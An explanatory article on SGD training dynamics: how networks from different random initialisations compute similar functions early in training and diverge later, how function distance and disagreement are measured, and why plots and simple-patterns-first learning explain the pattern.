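# Early and late phases of SGD training: when networks from different initialisations learn the same function and when they diverge

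## Weights, functions and how to measure the distance between two networks

A neural network is a function that takes an input, such as the pixels of an image, and returns an output, such as a probability for each of ten labels. Its weights, often millions of numbers, determine which function it computes. Training begins with random weights and adjusts them step by step until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Two networks of the same design that begin with different random weights finish with very different weights, yet they tend to reach about the same accuracy. In *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) found that three networks with different starting weights computed almost the same function at first, changed in much the same way during the first stage of training, and diverged only later, although their weights were far apart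 throughout.

### Training by stochastic gradient descent

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

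A loss function puts a number on how badly the outputs fit the correct answers. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise it fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers it. Computing the gradient over all the training examples at every step would cost too much. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch instead:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L_B(w_t)$$

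Here $w_t$ is the vector of all the weights after $t$ steps, $L_B$ is the average loss on batch $B$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. An epoch is one pass through the shuffled training set, batch by batch. Because each batch is only a sample of the training set, each step points roughly downhill, and smaller batches make its direction less accurate.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, used a fairly typical setup to train a 14-layer ResNet (an image classifier with shortcut connections between its layers) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They trained for 500 epochs with batches of 512 images, which is about 98 steps per epoch and roughly 49,000 steps in total. The learning rate rose to 0.4 over the first three epochs and then gradually decreased.

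Warm-up is the initial climb in the learning rate. In its linear form, the learning rate at step $t$ is $\eta_{\max} \times t / T$, where $T$ is the length of the warm-up. According to *Gap Aware Mitigation of Gradient Staleness* (2019), warm-up is used because networks change quickly at the beginning, and full-sized steps can make the error jump. For pretraining language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual length at 1–5% of all steps. The first few epochs are therefore often a period of deliberately small steps, which matters when comparing "early" phases across experiments.

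Weight decay is a second common addition. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so that the rule becomes

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\, w_t - \eta \, \nabla L_B(w_t).$$

Summers and Dinneen set $\lambda$ to 0.0005. Ignoring momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, this shrinks every weight by 0.02% per step at the peak learning rate of 0.4. The shrinkage is meant to discourage over-fitting, where a network fits its training examples in ways that do not carry over to other examples.

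Training error is the share of training examples that a network gets wrong, and test error is the same share for examples not used in training. The hard part is generalisation, meaning good performance on new inputs. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that fitting the training set is seldom difficult. New inputs may resemble the training data (in-distribution) or differ from it systematically (out-of-distribution), as sketches differ from photographs. A network can do well on in-distribution inputs and badly on out-of-distribution ones.

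### What can differ between two runs

A run is one complete training of a network. Even if two runs share the same design, data and settings, several things can still differ:

- the initialisation, that is, the random weights before the first step;
- the data order, because most training programs reshuffle the examples every epoch;
- augmentation, the random cropping or flipping of training images, along with any other random operation inside the network during training;
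- the hardware, since a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order and round the sum differently.

The hardware effect is tiny for any single operation; in one test, Summers and Dinneen measured a 0.003% difference in the output. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) treats the effect as unavoidable on specialised chips, although its experiments on ordinary processors reduced the difference between runs to exactly zero. Summers and Dinneen could also switch the effect off on graphics processors, but this reduced speed by about 15%.

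A seed is a number that fixes the random choices of a run, but which choices it fixes depends on the program. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, reports results over three seeds, then adds a correction that the seed controlled the initial weights but did not control how the data was shuffled. The three runs therefore had different initialisations but the same data order. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, avoided this problem by writing a training program with separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation. With all three fixed, repeated runs produced the same network.

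Although the initialisation sets every weight at once, varying it alone makes finished networks differ about as much as varying other sources of randomness. Summers and Dinneen varied one source at a time and trained 100 networks for each. With only the initial weights varying, two finished networks gave different labels to 10.7% of the test images on average. The figure was 10.6% with only the data order varying, 10.7% with only augmentation and 10.5% with only the hardware rounding. Varying everything at once also gave 10.7%, so the effects are not additive. Language models look similar, though the evidence is thinner. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models of 300 million weights per condition, and the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 with only the initial weights varying, 0.0072 with only the data order varying and 0.0082 with both. Five runs estimate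 a standard deviation only to within about a third of its value, so these results support roughly equal effects but no finer ranking.

### Different weights, same function

Each setting of a network's weights is a point in parameter space, and each mapping from inputs to outputs is a point in function space. A setting of the weights determines exactly one function, but many settings give the same function.

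A network with one input $x$ and two hidden units is enough to show it. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the weights into the two units, $v_1$ and $v_2$ the weights out of them, and let the output be

$$f(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 x) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 x).$$

Suppose the first unit has weights $(u_1, v_1) = (2, 1)$ and the second has $(u_2, v_2) = (-1, 3)$. The output is 2 for $x = 1$ and 3 for $x = -1$. Swapping the two units along with their connections changes the list of weights from $(2, 1, -1, 3)$ to $(-1, 3, 2, 1)$, but the output is the same sum with its terms in the other order, so it is unchanged for every $x$.

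The straight-line distance between the two lists is $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$. The distance from the first list to a list of zeros, whose network outputs zero for every input, is only $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$. Measured by weights, the original network is closer to one that does nothing than to its own exact copy. Averaging the two lists gives $(0.5, 2, 0.5, 2)$, a network that outputs 0 for $x = -1$, where the original and its copy both output 3. This is a toy case of the error barriers that later experiments use to decide whether two trained networks lie in the same basin, a region of low loss.

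Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, a property called permutation symmetry. A layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and a layer of a hundred has about $10^{158}$. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) credits the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and catalogues several other symmetries. For instance, one can double the weights into a ReLU unit and halve the weights out of it without changing the function, so there are infinitely many equivalent settings of the weights. A large distance between the weights of two independently trained networks is therefore no evidence against their being reordered copies of each other. Finding out whether they are requires searching for the ordering that matches them best.

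In practice, the distance between two networks' weights says little about how much their functions differ. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared image classifiers trained from different initialisations and found that their weights were essentially at right angles, even though the networks reached similar accuracy. Benjamin and colleagues studied movement within a single run, using a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The same amount of weight movement went with a larger change in the function early in training than later. For most of training, the function also tended to change less in epochs when the weights moved further. Distance from the starting point rose in both weight space and function space, but the ratio between the two distances kept changing until the test error levelled off.

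### Three distances between functions

The alternative is to ignore the weights and compare outputs on the same inputs. Benjamin and colleagues used the L2 distance, which comes from the expected squared difference between the outputs of two networks $f$ and $g$:

$$\|f - g\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,|f(x) - g(x)|^2\,\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |f(x_i) - g(x_i)|^2.$$

Researchers have found that a few hundred examples are usually enough to estimate the average distance between two networks' outputs to within a few percent. That average depends on the kind of input used, so two networks that are close on photographs may be far apart on sketches.

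Kullback-Leibler divergence suits outputs that are probabilities. For predictions $p$ and $q$ it is $\sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/q_k)$, measured in nats. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value, and it grows without limit as $q_k$ approaches zero for an outcome where $p_k$ is positive. Symmetric alternatives include the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Bhattacharyya distance.

Disagreement is the simplest of the three measures. It is the share of test inputs on which the two networks' top labels differ.

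Take one image and two classes. The first network outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the second (0.6, 0.4). The squared difference is $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.23$ nats (in the other direction it is 0.31). The disagreement is zero, because both networks choose the first class. A second pair of predictions, close to the point where the label flips, gives the opposite picture:

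| Measure | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared difference | 0.18 | 0.0008 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.23 nats | 0.0008 nats |
| Disagreement | 0 | 1 |

So the claim that two networks "compute the same function" means little without a stated measure. This matters most at the start of training. Two untrained networks that both give each of ten classes a probability near 0.1 are almost identical by the first two measures, but they may disagree on most labels because tiny differences decide which class has the highest probability.

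### Why disagreement needs a correction for accuracy

Another problem with raw disagreement is that accuracy limits it. Two networks that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on at most 20% of them, and they reach that limit only if they never err on the same input. The limit falls as the networks improve, which pushes disagreement down even if they are not becoming more alike in other ways.

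Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, therefore divided disagreement by the amount to expect from chance. For two networks with error rates $p$ and $p'$ that err independently on $K$ classes, this is

$$Z = p(1-p') + p'(1-p) + pp'\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}.$$

The first two terms cover the cases where exactly one network is right, and the last covers those where both are wrong but predict different labels. With ten classes and 10% error each, the terms are 0.09, 0.09 and about 0.009, so chance disagreement is about 19%. An observed disagreement of 9% is about half of that. For two networks that guess at random, with 90% error each, the same formula gives 90%. Raw disagreement could therefore drop from 90% to 19% over training even if the two networks' errors stayed independent, simply because both became more accurate.

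On this scale 0 means identical labels and 1 means unrelated errors. The 10.7% disagreement that Summers and Dinneen found at 90% accuracy scores about 0.57, so their trained networks shared many errors but were far from interchangeable. The formula assumes that all images are equally hard and all wrong labels equally likely. Real test sets contain blurred or ambiguous images that most networks get wrong, which alone pulls the score below 1, so a value of 0.57 need not mean that two networks work in similar ways.

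Other corrections give different numbers. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan divided disagreement by the error rate of one network, which turns the 9% above into 0.9. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant that rescales disagreement between the lowest and highest values that the two error rates allow. Here those values are 0 and 20%, so the result is 0.45. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the correction is the same.

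### Three questions about early and late training

Discussions of the early phase often run three questions together.

1. When do the functions of different runs agree, and when do they diverge? Researchers answer this by measuring function distance between runs throughout training.
2. At what point does training settle which basin a run will end in? Here the usual method is to copy a partly trained network, train the copies on different data orders, and check whether the loss rises on the straight line between the results.
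3. When does generalisation become settled? That takes interventions, such as adding or removing weight decay at different epochs and comparing the final test errors.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The two-unit network and its swapped copy agree perfectly but have a barrier between them. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues found the reverse in trained networks that shared a basin but differed noticeably in the labels they gave. Equal test error does not establish whether two networks agree or share a basin, since two networks with 90% accuracy may disagree on anywhere from none to a fifth of the test images.

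## Three small networks on 5,000 images: a shared path, then divergence

Benjamin and colleagues trained a convolutional network, an image classifier that slides the same small filters across the whole picture, on 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They trained it three times, starting from different random weights, and saved the network after every epoch. They then measured the distance between every pair of saved networks, including pairs from different runs, in both weight space and function space.

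They used multidimensional scaling to turn these two tables of distances into pictures. This method places each saved network as a point on a flat page so that the distances between points match the measured distances as closely as possible. The axes themselves have no meaning. Each run appears as a chain of points, one per epoch.

The three networks start far apart in the weight-space picture and move further apart, although part of that distance only reflects the arbitrary order of their hidden units. In the function-space picture, they start at nearly the same point, follow nearly the same path and separate only late in training. By the end of training, all three had fitted the training images and classified about half of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

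### Why random networks start near the same function

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

*Temperature check* (Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues, 2020) points out that every class gets a probability close to $1/K$ when all the logits are small, while one class gets nearly all the probability when they are large.

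Suppose that two untrained networks each have ten logits between −0.1 and 0.1. Every probability then lies between 0.083 and 0.120, and the squared difference between the two networks' output probabilities is at most about 0.013. Two trained networks that confidently predict different classes have a squared difference of 2, about 150 times as much. Random networks start close together because they all give nearly equal probability to every class, whatever the image. If the initial weights were large enough to produce large logits, untrained networks would be confident and would differ from the start.

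The same theory suggests why the functions then move together for a while. For very small steps, and while the weights have not moved far, Agarwala and colleagues describe the change in the logits as

$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = \tilde\eta\,\Theta\,(Y - p),$$

where $\tilde\eta$ is a rescaled learning rate, $Y$ holds the correct labels, $p$ holds the predicted probabilities, and $\Theta$ measures how much learning from one image changes the output on another. At the start, $Y - p$ is almost the same in every run: about 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for each of the others. If $\Theta$ is also similar, the first steps change all the functions in much the same way. The time it takes to change the logits substantially grows roughly in proportion to their initial size, so networks with larger initial logits hold on to their random starting function for longer.

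Untrained networks already differ if one compares their labels instead of their probabilities. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, gave CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs to untrained two-layer convolutional networks. With one common design (ReLU units and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch), a network most often put either all the images or none of them in the "dog" class, depending on its initial weights. Two such networks could disagree on every image. With tanh units, which have a smooth S-shaped response, and average pooling, most networks split the images about evenly. Jordan found that untrained CIFAR-10 networks had an average accuracy of 10%, with individual networks ranging from 6% to 14%.

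### The function changes less for each unit of weight change

Benjamin and colleagues also compared movement in the two spaces within a single run. For two moments $a$ and $b$ in a run, the ratio of function change to weight change is

$$\rho = \frac{\|f_b - f_a\|}{\|w_b - w_a\|}.$$

This ratio stopped falling near epoch 60, around when the test error stopped improving, but the network kept moving in both spaces. The function can therefore keep changing while the test error stays flat, because a network can correct some mistakes while making as many new ones, so runs can drift apart without any visible change in their accuracy.

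Some of the fall in the ratio may simply reflect more confident predictions and larger weights. If the outputs are probabilities, confident predictions change little when the logits change. With two classes, raising one logit by 0.1 adds about 0.025 to a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.001 to a probability of 0.99. Many networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. Doubling all the weights that feed into such a step leaves the function almost unchanged, so a weight change of a given size has less effect once the weights have grown. Benjamin and colleagues found that the trends depended on batch normalisation and weight decay, which fits this explanation.

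The match in timing between the ratio and the test error comes from one kind of network, so it isn't evidence that one causes the other. We also can't use epoch 60 as the point when the three runs separated, because those runs came from a different experiment with a tenth of the data.

A few hundred images are usually enough to measure function distance, but measuring the change from one epoch to the next took nearly 1,000. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images. If the standard deviation of the squared differences across images is about equal to their mean, 400 images estimate the mean to within about 5%. If it is 1.6 times the mean, the same accuracy takes about 1,000 images. The standard deviation could be that large between neighbouring epochs if most of the change falls on a few images.

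### How much three runs can establish

Three runs give only three pairs to compare at each epoch. That is enough to show that networks can share a path and then diverge, but not to estimate how often they do or how much the time of divergence varies.

The small training set is a more serious limitation. A network that fits all 5,000 training images but gets half of the test images wrong has overfitted heavily. If all three networks label the training images correctly, they agree on those images, so any remaining disagreement must be about other images. Two networks with independent errors would disagree on 72% of the test images at 50% accuracy, compared with 19% at 90% accuracy. The late divergence might therefore be much smaller in networks trained on more data.

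The experiment also did not separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the data order. Fort and colleagues tried to do so in their work on deep ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. They found that both made finished networks differ, but the initial weights had the larger effect, and data order mattered more at higher learning rates. Summers and Dinneen found the two effects about equal, so the balance probably depends on the training setup.

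If each run had 50 saved networks, there would be 150 points with 11,175 distances between them, and no flat arrangement on a page could match them all. Smooth curves in the plot are also weak evidence of an orderly path. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) studied principal component analysis, a close relative of multidimensional scaling that keeps the directions in which the points vary most. They proved that even a random walk in a space with very many dimensions becomes a smooth curve when flattened this way, and that two dimensions capture about 80% of its variance.

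This problem affects the shape of each curve more than the closeness of the three runs. Independent random walks from a common starting point separate immediately, because random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. The shared path in function space therefore needs another explanation, such as the similar errors at the start of training.

### A picture in which the runs look separate

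A plot by Fort and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They trained a small convolutional network on the full CIFAR-10 training set from three initialisations, reaching 64% test accuracy. For a set of images, they collected the probabilities predicted by each checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) and plotted them in two dimensions using t-SNE. In the plot, checkpoints from the same run are close together and the three runs are far apart.

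The drawing method explains part of the contrast. Multidimensional scaling tries to reproduce all the distances, but t-SNE mainly tries to keep near neighbours together. It first converts distances into neighbour probabilities:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The method chooses a different width $\sigma_i$ for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. As a result, t-SNE tends to spread out tight groups and compress loose ones. Early checkpoints from different runs may therefore appear far apart in the plot even when they are almost identical as functions.

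The size of the gaps is also unreliable. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that data with arbitrarily weak clusters can produce exactly the same plot as data with strong ones. For example, suppose checkpoints are at distance 1 within a run and distance 2 between runs. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes the distances to about 10.05 and 10.20. Checkpoints from different runs are now only 1.5% further apart than checkpoints from the same run, but the t-SNE plot is the same.

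Fort and colleagues had evidence for the separation besides the plot. Different runs disagreed on more labels than checkpoints of the same run did. When they gave photographs of house numbers, which are out-of-distribution inputs, to networks trained on CIFAR-10, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.384 between independent runs and 0.153 within a run. These results show that finished runs differ, but not when they became different.

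Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, used t-SNE to follow 100 networks with different initialisations as they learned to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. Half of the networks had been pre-trained, with each layer first learning from the images without labels. Within each half, the runs moved together at first, then diverged after about seven epochs and never came close again. Test error also improved little after the seventh epoch. With 50 runs of each kind, this is better evidence than three runs that the pattern is not a fluke, though the task was easier.

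Erhan and colleagues then plotted the same networks with Isomap, which tries to preserve distances measured along chains of neighbouring points. In this plot, the networks without pre-training again spread out during training, but the pre-trained networks became more alike. The earlier method, applied to the same outputs, had suggested that the pre-trained networks diverged.

The choice of checkpoints can matter as much as the drawing method. With batches of 128 images, an epoch lasts about 39 steps on 5,000 images and 391 steps on 50,000. Checkpoints saved once per epoch may therefore miss most of a shared path on the full dataset that they would capture in detail on a smaller one.

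A small invented example shows how the same runs can produce both pictures. Two runs share some movement in function space, and each also moves in its own direction, orthogonal to the shared movement and to the other run's direction.

| Epoch | Shared movement from the start | Private movement of each run | Distance moved since the previous row | Distance between the runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
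| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | – | 0.3 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 9 | 4 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 60 | 10 | 5 | 1.4 | 7.1 |

A plot of all four rows would show a shared path that splits in two. A plot of only epochs 20 and 60 would show two separate clusters, because each run moves 1.4 between those epochs while the runs are at least 5.7 apart.

The last two columns show the shared path and the later divergence without a plot. At epoch 5, each run has moved about four times as far as the gap between them, and by epoch 60 the gap is five times the latest movement. For real networks, such a table should report training images and unseen images separately, since networks can agree on training images but differ on unseen ones. It should also compare runs at equal training loss, not just at equal epochs, because two runs that pass through the same functions at different speeds would otherwise look as if they had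 diverged.

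## What networks learn while they still agree

Different runs begin near the same function and take similar first steps because their initial outputs are small. That does not explain what they learn over the next few epochs, or why they would all learn the same thing. One possibility is that they all learn a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the products and picks a class by whether the total is above a threshold.

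### Early progress mostly matches a linear classifier

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained networks on two-class tasks, such as distinguishing animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They measured how much of each network's performance a linear classifier could account for.

Their measure uses mutual information, which counts how many bits one quantity gives about another. If $F$ is the network's prediction, $L$ the linear classifier's prediction and $Y$ the correct label, the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains is

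$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L).$$

The first term is the information that the network's prediction gives about the label. The second is the information that the network's prediction adds when the linear classifier's prediction is already known.

Suppose that both classifiers are right on 75% of images and the two classes are equally common. Each then gives 0.19 bits about the label. If they always make the same prediction, the network adds nothing and the linear classifier explains all of its performance. If their errors are independent, the network adds 0.14 bits and the explained share is 0.24. The share is above zero because two classifiers that are usually right overlap anyway, so Nakkiran and colleagues also calculated it for a random classifier with the same accuracy as the linear one. These are the shares at the point where the network first performed as well as the linear classifier:

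| Task | Accuracy of the best linear classifier | Share explained by the linear classifier | Share explained by a random classifier of equal accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or vehicles | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first five classes or last five | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic points, labelled by a linear rule plus a sine wave | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

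The networks kept improving after this point, but the amount the linear classifier explained stayed about level, even once the networks had fitted every training example. Later learning therefore added to the early rule without replacing it. Two runs that diverge late can still share this early rule.

Between a fifth and a quarter of the performance at that point came from something other than the linear rule, so the linear stage is a strong tendency, not a sharply separate phase. The network itself can be nonlinear, as long as it gives nearly the same labels as a linear classifier on the kind of inputs it receives.

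Nakkiran and colleagues repeated each experiment from ten random initialisations. In three of the four tasks, they compared every run with the same linear classifier. This gives indirect evidence that the runs agreed with each other, because if two networks each differ from the classifier on 5% of images, they can differ from each other on at most 10%.

On the third task in the table, unlike the others, several linear classifiers do about equally well, so the initial weights could influence which one a network learns. The researchers therefore fitted the linear classifier to the network's own early outputs. The 0.74 shows that each run learned something close to linear, but not that different runs learned the same linear rule.

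They also tested nonlinear rules by comparing an 18-layer ResNet on this task with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. The smaller networks explained 0.68, 0.72 and 0.72 of the ResNet's performance, respectively, while random classifiers of equal accuracy explained 0.20, 0.31 and 0.40. The explained amounts levelled off one after another, as expected if the ResNet learned increasingly complex functions, but the stages were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks.

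A network that learns simple features first does not necessarily learn only simple features. In 2020, Shah and colleagues paired handwritten digits with photographs, always placing a zero next to a car and a one next to a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, but their networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change the predictions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the strongest directions in what networks learn from this dataset and reports that they do learn about the photographs. The two results can both be true if what the networks learn about the photographs has little effect on the labels they predict.

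### The same examples in the same order

In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) found direct evidence that networks with different initial weights learn the same things. They trained 27 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, giving each network different initial weights and a different data order. At several points in training, they calculated the share of networks that classified each image correctly.

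Before training, these shares clustered around the level of chance. After a few epochs, and often after just one, most images fell into two groups, a larger one that nearly every network got wrong and a smaller one that nearly every network got right. As training went on, images moved from the first group to the second. If 27 networks were each right half the time, independently of one another, the chance that they would all be right or all be wrong on a given image would be only about one in 67 million.

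Averaging an image's share over all of training gives a score for how early networks learn it. The scores from two separate groups of 13 ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another modern design, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and much less accurate one. At equal accuracy, ResNet-50 and AlexNet got mostly the same images right. ResNet-50 then learned images that AlexNet never learned.

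The figure of 0.99 overstates how closely two single runs match, because averaging over 13 networks removes much of the variation between them. If any two runs have a correlation of $r$, then averages over two groups of $n$ runs have a correlation of

$$R = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

With $n = 13$ and $R = 0.99$, this gives $r \approx 0.88$, which is still a strong match but allows for real differences between runs.

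Groups of networks trained on different random samples of 1,000 clothing images also learned the common test images in a similar order. Hacohen and colleagues found the same two-group pattern in 100 networks that sorted programming questions by language. On a small set of mammal photographs, ordinary networks first learned the images that linear networks could also learn, then harder ones, which fits the results of Nakkiran and colleagues.

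On these datasets, the shared order held throughout training. This is compatible with the late divergence of the functions, because most images can fall into the two groups while any two networks still disagree on a sizeable minority. Summers and Dinneen measured 10.7% disagreement between fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, so a pair still agrees on nearly 90% of the images.

Averages over many networks also hide changes within each one. Hacohen and colleagues found that once most networks had learned an image, they rarely forgot it. But when Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) followed a single ResNet-18 in *Trivial or impossible*, an average of 12.4% of its decisions on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images changed from one epoch to the next. Between the last two epochs, the number of images it classified correctly rose by only about 14.

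More recent work suggests that models agree less closely on the order of learning later in training. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) estimates when two models trained on different mixtures of data learned the same validation examples. For the 5,955 examples that both models learned during the recorded period, the broad order matched, but the exact positions varied more among examples learned late. This is consistent with early agreement and late divergence, although the different mixtures could have caused some of the variation. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports a similar regularity at the coarser level of skills, which emerged in a consistent order across families and sizes of language models, but at varying times.

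### Averages and correlations before finer detail

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, studied what networks use to recognise images, which we cannot tell from which images they learn first. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on three artificial copies of it, and tested each trained network on the real images.

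The crudest copy kept only each class's average image and its covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together. The researchers drew new images from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with these properties. They made the other two copies with generative models, one with a set of adversarial networks and the other with a diffusion model, which produced more realistic images.

| Training images | Steps for which test accuracy matched training on real images | Approximate epochs |
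| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian copy (means and covariances only) | 50 | 0.13 |
| Copy from adversarial networks | 1,000 | 2.6 |
| Copy from a diffusion model | 2,000 | 5.1 |

For the first 50 steps, the network did as well as if the images had contained only averages and covariances. Those steps covered about an eighth of an epoch in a 200-epoch training run.

Refinetti and colleagues explained this for a single artificial neuron. Its weights first point along $m$, the difference between the average inputs of the two classes. They then turn towards $\Sigma^{-1} m$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes, and only later respond to higher-order statistics. Suppose the class averages differ by 1 on each of two uncorrelated inputs, whose variances within a class are 1 and 4. The neuron first weights both inputs equally, then gives the second a quarter of the weight of the first because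 it is noisier. Its decision boundary stays a straight line, so a learner can start using more complex statistics without learning a more complex function.

The same order appeared in a simpler convolutional network, in DenseNet and in a vision transformer. It also appeared in a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, whose initial weights were therefore large and strongly correlated. This suggests that the order of learning does not depend on starting from small random weights.

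Refinetti and colleagues used the same initial weights for all three repeats of each experiment and varied only the data order and augmentation, so their results show what a network learns first but not whether networks from different initialisations agree. They also compared accuracy rather than the labels the networks gave to individual images.

*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) later used copies of CIFAR-10 to show the same order in networks that learn to generate images by removing noise. For language, *Position* (2026) cites work by Belrose and colleagues on real data, and findings that language models match the frequencies of single words before those of word pairs and triples. Runs from several seeds, discussed below, show the same pattern.

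*Position* also raises a rival explanation. Networks might learn whatever patterns occur most often, and natural data might happen to contain many patterns that averages and covariances describe well. Separating the two explanations would require data in which a complicated pattern is more common than a simple one.

### Why strong patterns come first

A short calculation shows how the same training process can produce early agreement and later divergence. The quantity $\Theta$ in the previous section measures how much learning from one image changes the output on another. A table of such numbers for all pairs of training images is a kernel, written $K$ here. Suppose that $K$ stays fixed during training, that the loss is the squared error and that the steps are very small. With $f$ for the network's outputs on the training images and $y$ for the targets,

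$$\frac{df}{dt} = K\,(y - f).$$

The kernel has special directions, its eigendirections, each of which is a pattern across the training images that $K$ only stretches or shrinks. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue $\lambda$. If $e_i$ is the part of the error that lies along direction $i$, the equation splits into separate ones:

$$\frac{de_i}{dt} = -\lambda_i e_i, \qquad e_i(t) = e_i(0)\,e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

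If a strong direction has $\lambda = 1$ and a weak one has $\lambda = 0.05$, the network has learned 95% of the strong pattern by $t = 3$, since $1 - e^{-3} \approx 0.95$, but only 14% of the weak one. It reaches 95% of the weak pattern at $t = 60$.

On an unseen input $x$, each pattern contributes as the network learns it:

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i c_i(x)\left(1 - e^{-\lambda_i t}\right).$$

The number $c_i(x)$ describes how pattern $i$ extends to the input $x$. Suppose that two runs learn the training images at the same rates and start with an output of zero on $x$. Both have $c = 1$ for the strong pattern, but for the weak pattern the first run has $c = 1.5$ and the second has $c = -1.5$. The sign of the output determines the predicted class.

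| Time | Output of the first run | Output of the second run | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 0.05 | 1.90 |
| 60 | 2.43 | −0.43 | 2.85 |

The runs agree fairly well at $t = 3$ and are far apart by $t = 60$. The difference between their outputs grows smoothly from the start, but they give $x$ the same label until about $t = 22$. Label disagreement can therefore make the separation look sudden even though the function distance grows gradually.

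Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, proved a related result for wide networks of many layers but no nonlinear functions. In these networks, the strong directions are the principal components of the images, the directions in which the images vary most. Early in training, the combined weights in direction $j$ follow

$$w_j(t) \approx \lambda_j^{\,t}\, w_j(0) + \left(1 - \lambda_j^{\,t}\right) w_j^{\mathrm{opt}}, \qquad \lambda_j = 1 - \mu d_j L.$$

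Here $\lambda_j$ is the shrinking factor per step (not the eigenvalue above), $\mu$ is the learning rate, $d_j$ is the strength of the direction, $L$ is the number of layers and $w_j^{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the best solution. After 50 steps, the random initial weights keep only 0.5% of their influence in a strong direction where $\mu d_j L$ is 0.1, but 95% in a weak direction where it is 0.001. As expected, when ten linear networks were trained from different initial weights, the variation between them disappeared first in the strongest directions.

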